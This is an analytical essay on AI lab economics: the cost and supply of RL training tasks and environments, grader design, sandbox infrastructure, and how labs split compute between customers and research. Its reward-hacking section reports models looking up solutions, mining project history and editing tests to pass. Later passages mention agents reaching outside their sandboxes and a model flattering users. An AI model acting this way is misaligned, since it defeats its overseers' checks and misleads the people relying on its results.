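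Accounts differ on what will travel between the sites. Microsoft says the sites cooperate on a single training job almost in real time. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* says gradient calculation stays within one site and only less urgent work crosses the network. Microsoft has dedicated 120,000 miles of fibre to this network, far more than rollouts alone would justify, so it probably wants at least the option of splitting pretraining across sites too.

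## The supply of environments and tasks to train on

The chips at a lab's rollout sites are useful for RL only if the model has tasks it can learn from. Pretraining could start from the text of the internet, but *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) points out that no comparable collection exists for RL, so people have to make most of the tasks from scratch.

### Two environments and their prices

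An environment for coding can be a copy of a software project from just before its programmers fixed a bug. It usually runs in a container, an isolated package with its own files and tools. The model's task is to fix the bug, and it can read files, edit them and run commands. The grader then runs the project's tests. The fix succeeds if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and those that passed before still do.

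An environment for office work can be an imitation of a spreadsheet program, filled with invented sales data. One task might be to make a pivot table of revenue by region. The model clicks and types in the program, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. Once developers have built the imitation, they can write hundreds of tasks for it, whereas a coding environment often has only one task.

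Labs use imitation websites partly because real ones try to keep bots out. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) describes agents running into captchas and other anti-bot measures at unpredictable moments, which makes a training run hard to debug.

For a study published by Epoch AI around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that sell environments:

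| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Typical task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Very complex software task (rare) | $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |

Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. The website price comes from SemiAnalysis, and the Slack price comes from a single interviewee.

The website copies themselves are cheap by a lab's standards. Spread over 300 tasks, even the $300,000 copy adds only $1,000 to the cost of each. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of copies, which it can reuse for later models. Five hundred copies at $20,000 each would cost $10 million. But a cheap copy may be worthless. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many sellers have an AI model throw together a buggy website that is useless for training.

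### Too easy, too hard and used up

Because a group of attempts with identical scores teaches the model nothing, a lab needs tasks that the model solves sometimes but not always. For a hard task with success rate p, the chance that n attempts include at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 12% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
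| 10% | 81% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed at a task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Below that, the number of attempts needed becomes impractical. At a 2% success rate, 64 attempts give a 73% chance of at least one success. At 0.1%, a lab would need about 1,300 attempts for the same chance.

A task that the model never solves may be impossible, for example because a file is missing or the grader rejects correct answers. Failed attempts alone don't prove this, since a model that solves a task on 2% of attempts will still fail 128 times in a row about 8% of the time. One way to check is to have a second person solve the task without seeing the answer.

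As the model improves, it solves tasks more often, and they eventually become useless for training. One interviewee suggested starting with a mix of tasks that the model solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time. Training on the easier ones helps the model start solving some of the 0% tasks. Once it solves a task about 70% of the time, the lab might drop that task.

Dropping a task once the model succeeds 70% of the time is a little surprising, because the model can still learn plenty from it. At that rate, all the attempts in a group of 16 succeed only 0.3% of the time. A lab that was very short of tasks would presumably keep each one until the success rate was well above 90%. Dropping it at 70% makes sense if the lab has harder tasks waiting and chip time is scarcer than tasks.

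Developers can reuse dropped tasks to train the next model, but if that model starts out stronger, fewer of them will be hard enough. Old tasks also become unrealistic. According to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), a good coding task in July 2026 had the model direct several other agents, a way of working that didn't exist seven months earlier.

New tasks become more expensive as models improve, because people have to work harder to find something the models can't already do. Kan and colleagues report that Mechanize, a company that sells environments, pays software engineers over $400,000 a year and expects one good task a week from each. That is about $8,000 in wages per task.

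### Cheating the grader

A model can learn the wrong thing even from a task of the right difficulty. Reward hacking is when the model gets a high score without doing what the designer wanted. Interviewees described models that searched for the solution online, or looked through a project's history for later versions in which the programmers had already fixed the bug. Patel and Kourabi write that a third-party evaluator found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited the tests so that they would pass.

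Hard tasks are especially vulnerable to cheating. If one attempt in 64 succeeds, the usual formula gives that attempt an advantage of +7.9, compared with +1 for each success when half the attempts succeed. A single successful cheat on a hard task is therefore strongly reinforced. If the model solves a task honestly in 2% of attempts and cheats successfully in another 2%, half of the rewarded attempts reinforce cheating, and its share will grow if cheating is easier to repeat than solving the problem.

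Barber and Denain's interviewees most often named resistance to reward hacking as the main test of quality, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. One founder said checking for it takes "many many iterations". According to Patel and Kourabi, this work is hard to plan because designers often learn of a loophole only after the model has found it. Anthropic reduced reward hacking in Claude 4 by improving its environments, making the reward signals clearer and monitoring the runs, all of which takes skilled people.

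### Whether tasks are a binding constraint

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much compute a lab uses on each task. They work at Mechanize, so they benefit if labs pay more for tasks. They started from the price of Grok 4, $15 per million output tokens, and from rollouts that averaged about 100,000 tokens in their experience. Rollout length was growing about fivefold a year, so they assumed 500,000 tokens by August 2026:

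- One attempt: 500,000 tokens at $15 per million = $7.50
- One training run: 64 attempts = $480
- Five uses of the task in research and production runs = $2,400

If a lab uses $2,400 of compute on a task, they argue, it would be foolish to save money by buying a task for $100. Buying a $1,000 task instead would raise the total cost from $2,500 to $3,400, so the better task is worth buying if it teaches the model at least 36% more.

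That conclusion depends on valuing the compute at what customers would pay for it. This is reasonable if the lab could have sold the tokens, but producing them costs the lab much less. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic kept about 85% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026. At that margin, $2,400 of tokens costs about $360 to produce, and the $1,000 task would have to teach the model about three times as much as the $100 one.

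Checking a new task also costs $7.50 per attempt. If the seller or the lab runs 128 attempts to find out how hard the task is, the check costs $960 at customer prices, about as much as a typical task.

Labs' total spending on tasks looks small next to their spending on chips. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected $19 billion of research compute for 2026, of which $1 billion is about 5%. It is fairer to compare it with Anthropic's own compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of compute for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion is at most about 8% of a year's total. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for all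 compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, so the share has probably fallen since, unless spending on environments also rose.

A lab could be spending little on tasks because good ones are cheap and it already buys all it can use, or because it can't get good ones any faster at any price. Barber and Denain's interviews support the second explanation. One founder said the company's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality. Another said that experts are fairly easy to find, but that managing them and checking their work is hard. A researcher worried about how to tell whether contractors were just having a language model write the tasks.

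More recent prices suggest the same. In July 2026 Kan and colleagues priced a single decent coding task at $5,000 or more. 许, in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese report on a SemiAnalysis podcast from the same month, says the best ones cost over $10,000. A lab that pays $5,000 for a task presumably expects to gain more than that from it, so it must be short of good coding tasks, even if it is also short of chips. But the rise from $200–$2,000 may be smaller than it looks, because the newer figures cover only coding, may include exclusive deals, and are for harder tasks. Both figures also come from SemiAnalysis, so they don't independently confirm each other.

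Money has brought more people into making environments and tasks. Kan and colleagues report that the three largest sellers of expert data, Mercor, Surge and Handshake, each have annualised revenue above $1 billion. Experts logged 2.5 million hours on Mercor's platform in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 4,800 people working full time. In May, Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to making environments and tasks. 许 says the labs' combined data budgets for 2026 are well over $10 billion, but gives no breakdown. If that is right, spending on tasks is no longer trivial compared with spending on research compute.

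Even so, handmade tasks can't occupy many chips if Erdil and colleagues' assumptions are right. If each of Meta's 3,000 engineers makes one good task a week, they produce about 150,000 a year. At $2,400 of compute per task, they would use $360 million of compute a year, or only about $54 million if it is priced at the cost of running the chips. A lab with a research budget of $10 billion or more would have to run far more attempts per task, reuse tasks more often, or find most of its tasks elsewhere.

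Longer rollouts ease this problem. If tokens per attempt grow fivefold a year at a constant price per token, each task uses five times as much compute as the year before. Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year (You), so on these trends the company would need slightly fewer tasks each year to keep the same share of its chips busy. But the tasks would have to be much longer, which would make them harder to write and grade.

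The supply of good coding tasks at the frontier was probably a binding constraint in mid-2026, alongside the supply of chips. The evidence is much weaker for ordinary tasks. New tasks are probably most valuable to a lab whose training run is near its ScaleRL ceiling.

### Generated tasks, users' data and model graders

Software can produce coding tasks in large numbers without anyone writing them. Kourabi and Patel describe how this works for SWE-rebench, a public collection of such tasks. Its pipeline starts with 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to software projects on GitHub, and keeps those that solved a described problem and came with tests. A language model works out how to install each project, and the pipeline then runs the tests before and after the change. At least one test must fail before the change, and every test that failed must pass afterward. This leaves 21,336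 tasks, or about one for every 21 pull requests.

Another system, SWE-smith, creates its own bugs. It uses a language model to insert subtle errors into working code or reverse an old fix. It also uses simple rules to delete a loop or swap the branches of a condition. It keeps only bugs that make at least one existing test fail. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2, so the approach works at a useful scale.

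Kourabi and Patel believe that frontier labs combine both methods, and that some buyers acquire failed start-ups just for their private code repositories. This suggests that even automated methods can run short of good raw material. Erdil and colleagues argue that mass-produced tasks cover too narrow a range and give weaker signals. In August 2025 they predicted that labs would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year, which seems to have been right for coding tasks. Labs probably wouldn't pay $5,000 for handmade tasks if generated ones were equally good.

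Companies with popular products can also learn from their users what to train on. Kourabi and Patel say usage data let Cursor and Windsurf, another maker of coding tools, train competitive models without a large lab's resources. Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use its documents and spreadsheets, but Kourabi and Patel think internal politics have slowed its use of this advantage.

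In 2026, Meta began recording its employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements, though it later let them pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time. Kan and colleagues consider this some of the most valuable data available, because a task based on a recording is bound to be realistic, while an expert inventing a hard task from scratch often produces something contrived. People still have to turn the recordings into tasks, which is presumably part of the 3,000 engineers' job. Using people's reactions directly as a reward is also risky. Patel and Kourabi partly blame GPT-4o's flattery of users on RL with user preference data.

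Model graders make it possible to train on tasks that have no single right answer. An expert writes a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and a language model scores each attempt against it. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers, OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write the rubrics. Kan and colleagues write that most graders were rubrics by July 2026. They add that a language model can write most of a rubric when given thousands of recordings of people doing roughly the same job, so a human only has to review it and set the weights.

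This probably saves a lot of expert time, but it doesn't remove the need for quality control. A model can learn to write what the grader scores highly, just as it can learn to pass weak tests. Model graders also need chips. A grader that reads 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each in full must process 32 million input tokens for one task.

How many tasks a lab needs depends above all on how far skills carry over from one kind of work to another. Scale AI, which supplies training data to several labs, said that RL made up more than half of its training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Its head of RL environments said there was proof of some generalisation but that it had "fundamental limitations". A founder cited by Barber and Denain found that maths tasks are easy to make but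 transfer poorly. Both companies sell tasks and would benefit if skills transferred poorly. If skills do transfer poorly, a million more coding tasks won't much improve a model's accounting, and labs will need experts in every field they care about.

### Processors, sandboxes and slow tools

A lab also has to run its environments. Patel and Kourabi write that most of them run on ordinary processors (CPUs) in separate servers, so every command the model gives has to travel to another machine and the result has to come back. Each rollout needs its own sandbox, a copy of the environment isolated from other rollouts. Kourabi and Patel report that labs such as Moonshot AI can run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once.

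Slow tools can waste a lot of chip time. Suppose a coding agent writes 500,000 tokens at 64 tokens per second, which takes 2.2 hours, and stops 200 times to run tests that take 30 seconds each (the 200 and the 30 are invented). The tests add 1.7 hours, so the rollout spends 43% of its time waiting. A lab can keep the AI chips busy by having about 1.8 times as many rollouts open, so that some generate tokens while others wait. It then needs 1.8 times as many sandboxes, along with memory for the waiting rollouts' caches. Each rollout still takes just as long, so this doesn't help if the longest one determines how long the run takes.

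Simple sandboxes need few CPUs. If each used four CPU cores (also an invented number), 10,000 sandboxes would need 40,000 cores, which would fit in a few hundred servers. But Patel and Kourabi see great potential in realistic environments that use tens or hundreds of CPUs each. At 100 CPUs per environment, 10,000 rollouts would need a million CPUs, which could then become a serious constraint. Simulations of the physical world may also need graphics chips, because AI chips such as the H100 have little hardware for rendering images.

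Environments are harder to keep running reliably as tasks get longer. A model may start a program that uses up all the memory on its machine, or a browser session may crash after three hours. Computer-use tasks are the hardest to support because they need virtual machines and browser connections that stay up for hours.

The sandbox must also keep the model from reaching anything outside it. In the summer of 2026, after agents reached outside systems, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their RL. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused deployment-focused RL on its latest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August.

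## Serving customers and training models on the same chips

A lab can pause a training run and use the chips to serve customers, but at other times the two uses compete. Reasoning models write many more tokens per answer than older models did, and an agent may call the model hundreds of times to finish one job. According to the crowding-out argument, demand for tokens will therefore exceed the supply of chips, labs will put paying customers first, and training will get the chips that are left. There is decent evidence that demand is exceeding supply, but much less that training is being crowded out. Anthropic, which has published detailed accounts, gave a growing share of its compute to research while it had more demand than it could serve.

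### How fast demand is growing

The estimate that demand grows tenfold a year while supply grows 3.4-fold is based on two counts of tokens. Google says it processes 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products. Exponential View, a research newsletter, puts the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion per quarter, or about 5 billion per second. Epoch AI reports that both counts have been growing about tenfold a year.

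Token counts are a poor measure of how many chips are needed to serve customers. Most tokens are input, which takes less chip time per token than output. If there are eight input tokens for every output token, Google produces only about 130 million output tokens per second. Chip time per token also depends on the model. If Google moved its search summaries to a model with a tenth as many active weights, it could handle ten times as many tokens with the same amount of arithmetic. Token counts could also understate the chips needed, because agents' long inputs make each output token take more chip time.

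Epoch AI also estimated demand from how many tokens heavy users consume. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or roughly 1 million output tokens per person per day if input outnumbers output 25 to 1. Apple reportedly lets some engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If all the daily users consumed as much as Meta's staff, they would need around 200 million output tokens per second, rising to 4 billion if they all used Apple's full allowance.

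For requests with 25,000 input tokens, the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce about 6 billion output tokens per second, or 1.5 to 30 times the estimated demand. At the estimated growth rates, demand would take between about five months and just over three years to catch up. The Apple figure is surely too high for an average engineer, since an allowance is a maximum, but engineers aren't the only people who use tokens. These chips are also only about 40% of the world's AI capacity, and the calculation assumes they only serve customers. A shortage is therefore plausible, but these estimates aren't enough to tell when it would begin.

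Epoch AI expects prices to play a large part in rationing compute. People who need the best models would pay more for them, while everyday users would move to smaller, cheaper models that would soon match today's best.

### Anthropic's shortage

The most direct evidence of a shortage comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as writing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Anthropic has some reason to describe its position this way, because strong customer demand appeals to investors. But it has also spent a lot of money trying to address the shortage.

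An amendment of 2 November added third-quarter figures. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion that quarter on compute under short-term commitments, at a much higher price than it pays under multi-year ones. Total compute and infrastructure spending was $9.9 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, so short-term capacity made up about half of it. Anthropic expects to use more short-term capacity in the near term.

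This is how a company behaves when the supply of chips limits what it can do. Anthropic could have taken the chips from its own research, but it paid a premium to get them elsewhere, an option the crowding-out argument leaves out.

### How companies divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. The figures are based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they rely on a projection for the last quarter. The documents list $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI was spreading the cost of the research over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion.

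For 2025, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's cloud bill at $16.3 billion, and roughly half of the compute went to each use. The other figures below come from Anthropic's prospectus, from press reports about Anthropic's 2025 results, and from the share prospectuses of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai:

| Company and period | Research and internal use | Serving | Serving's share |
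|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least $1.2 billion | At most $1.1 billion | At most 49% |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | At most $3.0 billion | At most 34% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
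| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The two half-year rows for Anthropic count free use of its model, Claude, as serving. If only paying customers count, serving's share was at most 44% in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% of $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. The row for all of 2025 is less reliable because Epoch AI took the $4.1 billion from a press report and derived the $2.7 billion from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue.

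Serving customers slowed the growth of OpenAI's research compute in 2025 but didn't reduce it. Serving's share about doubled in a year while research's share fell from 74% to 50%, but research spending still rose by about 60%. OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled during 2025, according to Epoch AI, so research would have ended up with nearly three times as much despite its smaller share. If Microsoft's own use of OpenAI's models added another 25% to OpenAI's compute, serving's share in 2025 would be about 60%, but OpenAI couldn't have used Microsoft's chips for research.

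At Anthropic, by contrast, the share of spending that went to serving paying customers fell. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, spending on serving them grew 2.3-fold, while spending on research and internal use grew almost fivefold. Reports on the amended filing give only the total for the third quarter, so they don't show whether serving's share has continued to fall.

### What Anthropic's split hides

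Anthropic counts its own use of Claude as research and development, although the chips do the same work as when they serve customers. This use must be large, because Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Yet ordinary staff use probably explains little of the split. If each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees used Apple's full allowance of $300 a day for six months, the tokens would be worth $290 million at customer prices, or 5% of the $5.9 billion, and would cost Anthropic far less to produce. Only agents that run research largely by themselves, in numbers that don't depend on the size of the staff, could account for much of the total.

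Serving's share of compute fell while Anthropic had more demand than it could meet, so the fall is not evidence that demand was weak. Anthropic's spending on serving reflects how much it chose to supply, or was able to, rather than how much customers wanted. Suppose paying customers would have bought 50% more in the first half of 2026 (a hypothetical figure). Supplying all of it from the same stock of chips would have raised serving's share of compute from 34% to 47%, close to its share a year earlier.

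Each dollar Anthropic spent on serving paying customers brought in $1.14 of revenue in the first half of 2025 and $6.84 a year later. Rationing alone would have left this ratio about the same, because a customer whom Anthropic turns away adds neither cost nor revenue. Likelier reasons for the rise are more efficient models and software, busier chips and customers who pay more per token. These gains let each chip earn much more, so serving's share of the chips could fall while revenue grew 14-fold.

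### Experiments and final runs

Chips that leave research don't necessarily come out of the training run that produces the next model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' research compute went into the final runs for released models:

| Company | Research compute | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
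| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest pays for experiments at various scales, generated training data, basic research and models that are never released. Denain and Wu took the two Chinese companies' research spending from their prospectuses and matched it to models released about a quarter later. They converted each model's estimated FLOP into dollars, assuming a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00 and pretraining uses 15–35% of a chip's peak speed.

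MiniMax's higher share is mostly due to a video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the company's video models, its share is about 12%, close to the other two companies' shares. Denain and Wu wondered whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what works, but data from three companies, with such wide error bars, is too little to tell. These are also shares of spending, and because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, final runs make up a larger share of the FLOP.

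A lab that needs more chips for customers will probably cut experiments first. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $0.5 billion on final training runs and $4.5 billion on other research. If serving customers had taken another $1 billion of this, OpenAI could have kept its full budget for final runs and cut the other research by 22%. That year's models would still have come out on time, but later models would have been worse because OpenAI had not tested some methods at scale.

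RL is especially vulnerable to such cuts because experiments and failed runs can take most of its chip-hours, as they did for Olmo 3. However, these figures for the share used by final runs all predate very large RL runs, and final runs may now account for more of the total.

### Where the last chip should go

A company makes the best use of its chips when one more chip would be worth the same in serving as in research. In serving, that value is mostly today's revenue, while in research it is the additional revenue a better model would bring later, which is much harder to estimate.

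Judging by its own numbers, Anthropic seems to value research highly. If it had moved $1 billion of compute from research to unserved customers in the first half of 2026, and those customers had paid only a third as much per dollar of compute as the average customer, its revenue would have risen by about $2.3 billion. Anthropic didn't do this, or at least not enough to meet demand.

Part of the explanation may be that some unmet demand isn't worth much. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* notes that many customers pay by the token, but individual users can pay a fixed monthly subscription. Lifting a subscriber's usage limit uses chip time and brings in no extra money unless it keeps them from cancelling.

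The rest is presumably the value of the next model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to speed up AI research, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Rijo reports that the November amendment adds that the company may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration of progress by AI. If Anthropic believes this, a research chip is worth a lot to it, because the chip contributes to both a better model and faster research afterward.

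The third quarter shows the risk of falling behind. Anthropic's compute bill rose by almost 80%, from about $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion, but its revenue grew by only 47%. Revenue had grown by about 144% in the quarter before, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Price cuts and discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million, too little to account for the slowdown. Mowshowitz blames a temporary decline in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. If he is right, as he may well be, more chips for serving customers wouldn't have helped much. But the extra compute was also expensive, and some of it may have gone to research, so the figures don't prove his explanation.

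### Why near-equal shares can make sense

There is a simple argument for spending similar amounts on training and serving. It rests on the tradeoff between more training and more tokens per task. Suppose that ten times as much training lets the model do the same work with 10ᵃ times fewer tokens. If the developer raises its training bill by 1%, its serving bill falls by about a%. The cheapest split is the one at which these two amounts of money are equal, so:

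training bill = a × serving bill

If a is 1, meaning that ten times more training cuts the tokens needed per task by a factor of ten, training and serving should use equal amounts of compute. The number of tasks doesn't appear in the formula, so a model with twice as many users should get more training, but the split between training and serving stays the same.

This compares the training of one model with the serving of that same model, which comes later. At a growing company the difference matters. If compute grows fourfold a year and customers use a model about six months after its training, they need twice as much compute as the company's current customers do. The company should therefore spend 2a times as much on training as on serving at any given moment:

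| Ten times more training saves | a | Training's share over a model's life | Training's share at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the tokens (Ord's rate for RL) | 0.5 | 33% | 50% |
| 10 times the tokens | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 30 times the tokens (Ord's borrowed rate for pretraining) | 1.5 | 60% | 75% |

OpenAI's even split in 2025 matches the first row, and Anthropic's 66% or more for research in the first half of 2026 matches the second. So both companies could have been dividing their compute sensibly, and neither split is a sign of distress. But the formula doesn't explain much, because it can fit both splits. It treats all research as training, assumes that *a* stays constant, and leaves out the extra compute that bigger models need per token. Because nobody knows *a* to within a factor of two or three, a lab could get its split quite wrong without noticing.

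### Which chips can switch

The argument also assumes that chips can move freely between uses. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", but Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude on their own platforms for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this used about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, which would be a quarter of the compute used to serve customers. Epoch AI notes that a developer may lack the operational control to switch such chips to research.

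Chips that serve customers from scattered sites are of little use for pretraining, but they can generate rollouts for RL. The growth of RL therefore lets companies switch chips back and forth between serving customers and training models. Research and customers compete more directly for chips as a result, but each can also use chips the other leaves idle.

A company needs enough chips to serve customers in its busiest hour, so quite a lot of them should be idle at other times. Suppose it needs 40,000 chips at the peak, and demand swings evenly between that level and 40% of it at night. (These numbers are invented, as companies rarely publish how their load varies over the day.) On average 12,000 of the serving chips are idle, and 24,000 are idle in the quietest hour. If another 30,000 chips generate rollouts all day, using the idle ones as well would add 40% to the supply of rollouts. A company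 with long contracts would pay extra only for some electricity, since it pays for the chips whether it uses them or not.

When customers come back in the morning, many rollouts will be unfinished. The lab can save their text and the state of their environments, then resume them the following night. If a rollout is paused for 12 hours and the trainer updates the model every four hours, as measured for Kimi K2, the rollout falls three updates behind. Several systems have trained stably with delays that long. With an update every 22 minutes, the rollout would fall 33 updates behind, which is probably too stale to use. The trainer would also have far more data to process at night than during the day, so the lab would have to store some of it, making it even more stale.

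Customers may also use the off-peak capacity that rollouts would run on. A company with customers in Asia, Europe and America has a smaller gap between day and night demand, and it can sell night-time capacity at a discount for work that isn't urgent. If demand exceeds supply around the clock, as may be the case at Anthropic, there is no idle capacity for rollouts.

### Older and different chips

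Both OpenAI and Anthropic have mixed fleets of chips. OpenAI mostly rents under long-term contracts, so its chips stay in use for years. In Epoch AI's model of the company, OpenAI had about three Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) for every two of the newer Blackwells at the end of 2025. A company with a mixed fleet might hope to save the new chips for research and serve customers on the old ones, or the reverse.

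How well this works depends on how a lab connects the old chips. Take Kimi's reasoning rollouts again, assuming peak speeds and full memory. The weights fill 500 GB of the 640 GB in a server with eight H100s, leaving room for the caches of about 235 rollouts, or 29 per chip. A GB200 rack has room for about 300 per chip, because 72 chips share one copy of the weights. Both machines take around 24 milliseconds to read their entire memory and produce one token for every rollout. A GB200 therefore generates about ten times as many tokens as an H100, although it counts as only 2.5 H100-equivalents.

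If a lab could spread one copy of the model over nine of the old servers without losing speed, the gap would shrink to 2.5. But the links between servers are slower than those inside a rack, so the gap will shrink by less than that. Older chips are better suited to smaller models, which leave more of a server's memory free. Many of the models that labs train in experiments are small, so a lab could move its newest chips to serving and continue much of its research on the old ones.

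Moving work between different makes of chip is a separate problem. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD, and Trainium2 alone probably made up about half of its power capacity at the end of 2025. Every workload that moves from one make to another needs software that runs well on both. For RL, mixing different makes of chip is also likely to increase the numerical differences between the trainer and the rollout machines. Serving has no trainer to match, so it is probably easier to move to whatever chips are available.

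### Outbidding everyone else

A lab that is short of chips can also get them from other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The rest went to Google, Meta, xAI, smaller developers and companies running open models, and to uses such as recommender systems, image generation and biology.

So far, some of the crowding-out has probably happened outside the two companies. Colossus 1, which xAI agreed to rent to Anthropic, has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, around half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025. xAI was still expanding Colossus 2, so it may not have had to cut its own training. Smaller developers are in a worse position, because the same budget buys 23% less compute after a 30% rise in chip rental prices, and few of them have revenue growing as fast as Anthropic's.

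AI companies can't keep outbidding others for compute forever. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Well before then, their compute growth would have to slow towards the growth rate of chip production, and it would become much harder to add chips for customers without taking them from research.

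## Paying for compute from usage instead of capital raised in advance

OpenAI and Anthropic can outbid other companies for chips only while someone provides the money. A developer pays for a pretraining run months before the model can earn anything, so investors usually have to fund it and risk the model disappointing. Test-time compute looks easier to finance, because a customer who wants a long answer pays for its tokens at about the time the chips produce them. The argument goes that if more progress comes from longer reasoning, developers can pay for more of their compute from sales and raise less capital in advance.

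Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, compares the older language-model business to software, because developing a model costs a lot but serving each additional customer costs little. Every company therefore has a reason to set low prices and win as many customers as it can, which tends to leave only a handful of companies. He suggests that this would change if the next hundredfold increase in compute went into answering questions instead of pretraining, and that smaller companies might then have more room to compete.

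In his later essay on the same subject, Ord stresses that developers pay for longer reasoning at every use, so they can't spread the cost over more uses. Whether this cost outweighs the savings from a smaller initial outlay depends on how many answers a developer sells.

### Two developers with equally good models

Suppose Alder spends $1 billion on training, while Birch spends $100 million and compensates with longer reasoning. By Ord's rule of thumb, ten times as much inference compute is worth 10^0.7, or about five, times as much pretraining compute. Birch therefore needs 10^(1 ÷ 0.7), or about 27, times as many tokens per answer to make up for the tenfold gap in training.

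Birch's tokens are cheaper, however. The standard way to use ten times more training compute is to make the model about 3.2 times as large and train it on 3.2 times as much text, so each of Alder's tokens takes 3.2 times as much arithmetic. Birch's answers then cost 27 ÷ 3.2, or about 8.5 times, as much as Alder's. If Alder's cost 1 cent each (an invented figure), the two companies' total costs are equal at:

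($1 billion − $100 million) ÷ ($0.085 − $0.01) = 12 billion answers

| Answers sold | Alder's total cost | Birch's total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 million | $100 million |
| 1 billion | $1,010 million | $185 million |
| 12 billion | $1,120 million | $1,120 million |
| 50 billion | $1,500 million | $4,350 million |

GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for about four months. Over a life that short, Birch's approach is cheaper below roughly 95 million answers a day. But this break-even point is very uncertain, because the studies behind Ord's rule imply that Birch needs 10 to 100 times as many tokens. At 10 times, the break-even point is 42 billion total answers, and at 100 times it is 3 billion.

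Birch does much better if only some questions are hard. Ord points out that a developer can match inference compute to the task, using perhaps a thousand times the usual amount for a deep maths problem and no extra for an easy one. If a tenth of Birch's questions need long reasoning and its small model answers the rest at normal length, its average answer costs 1.1 cents and the crossing moves to about 680 billion answers. Alder could respond by sending easy questions to a small model of its own, which would bring the crossing back to 120 billion.

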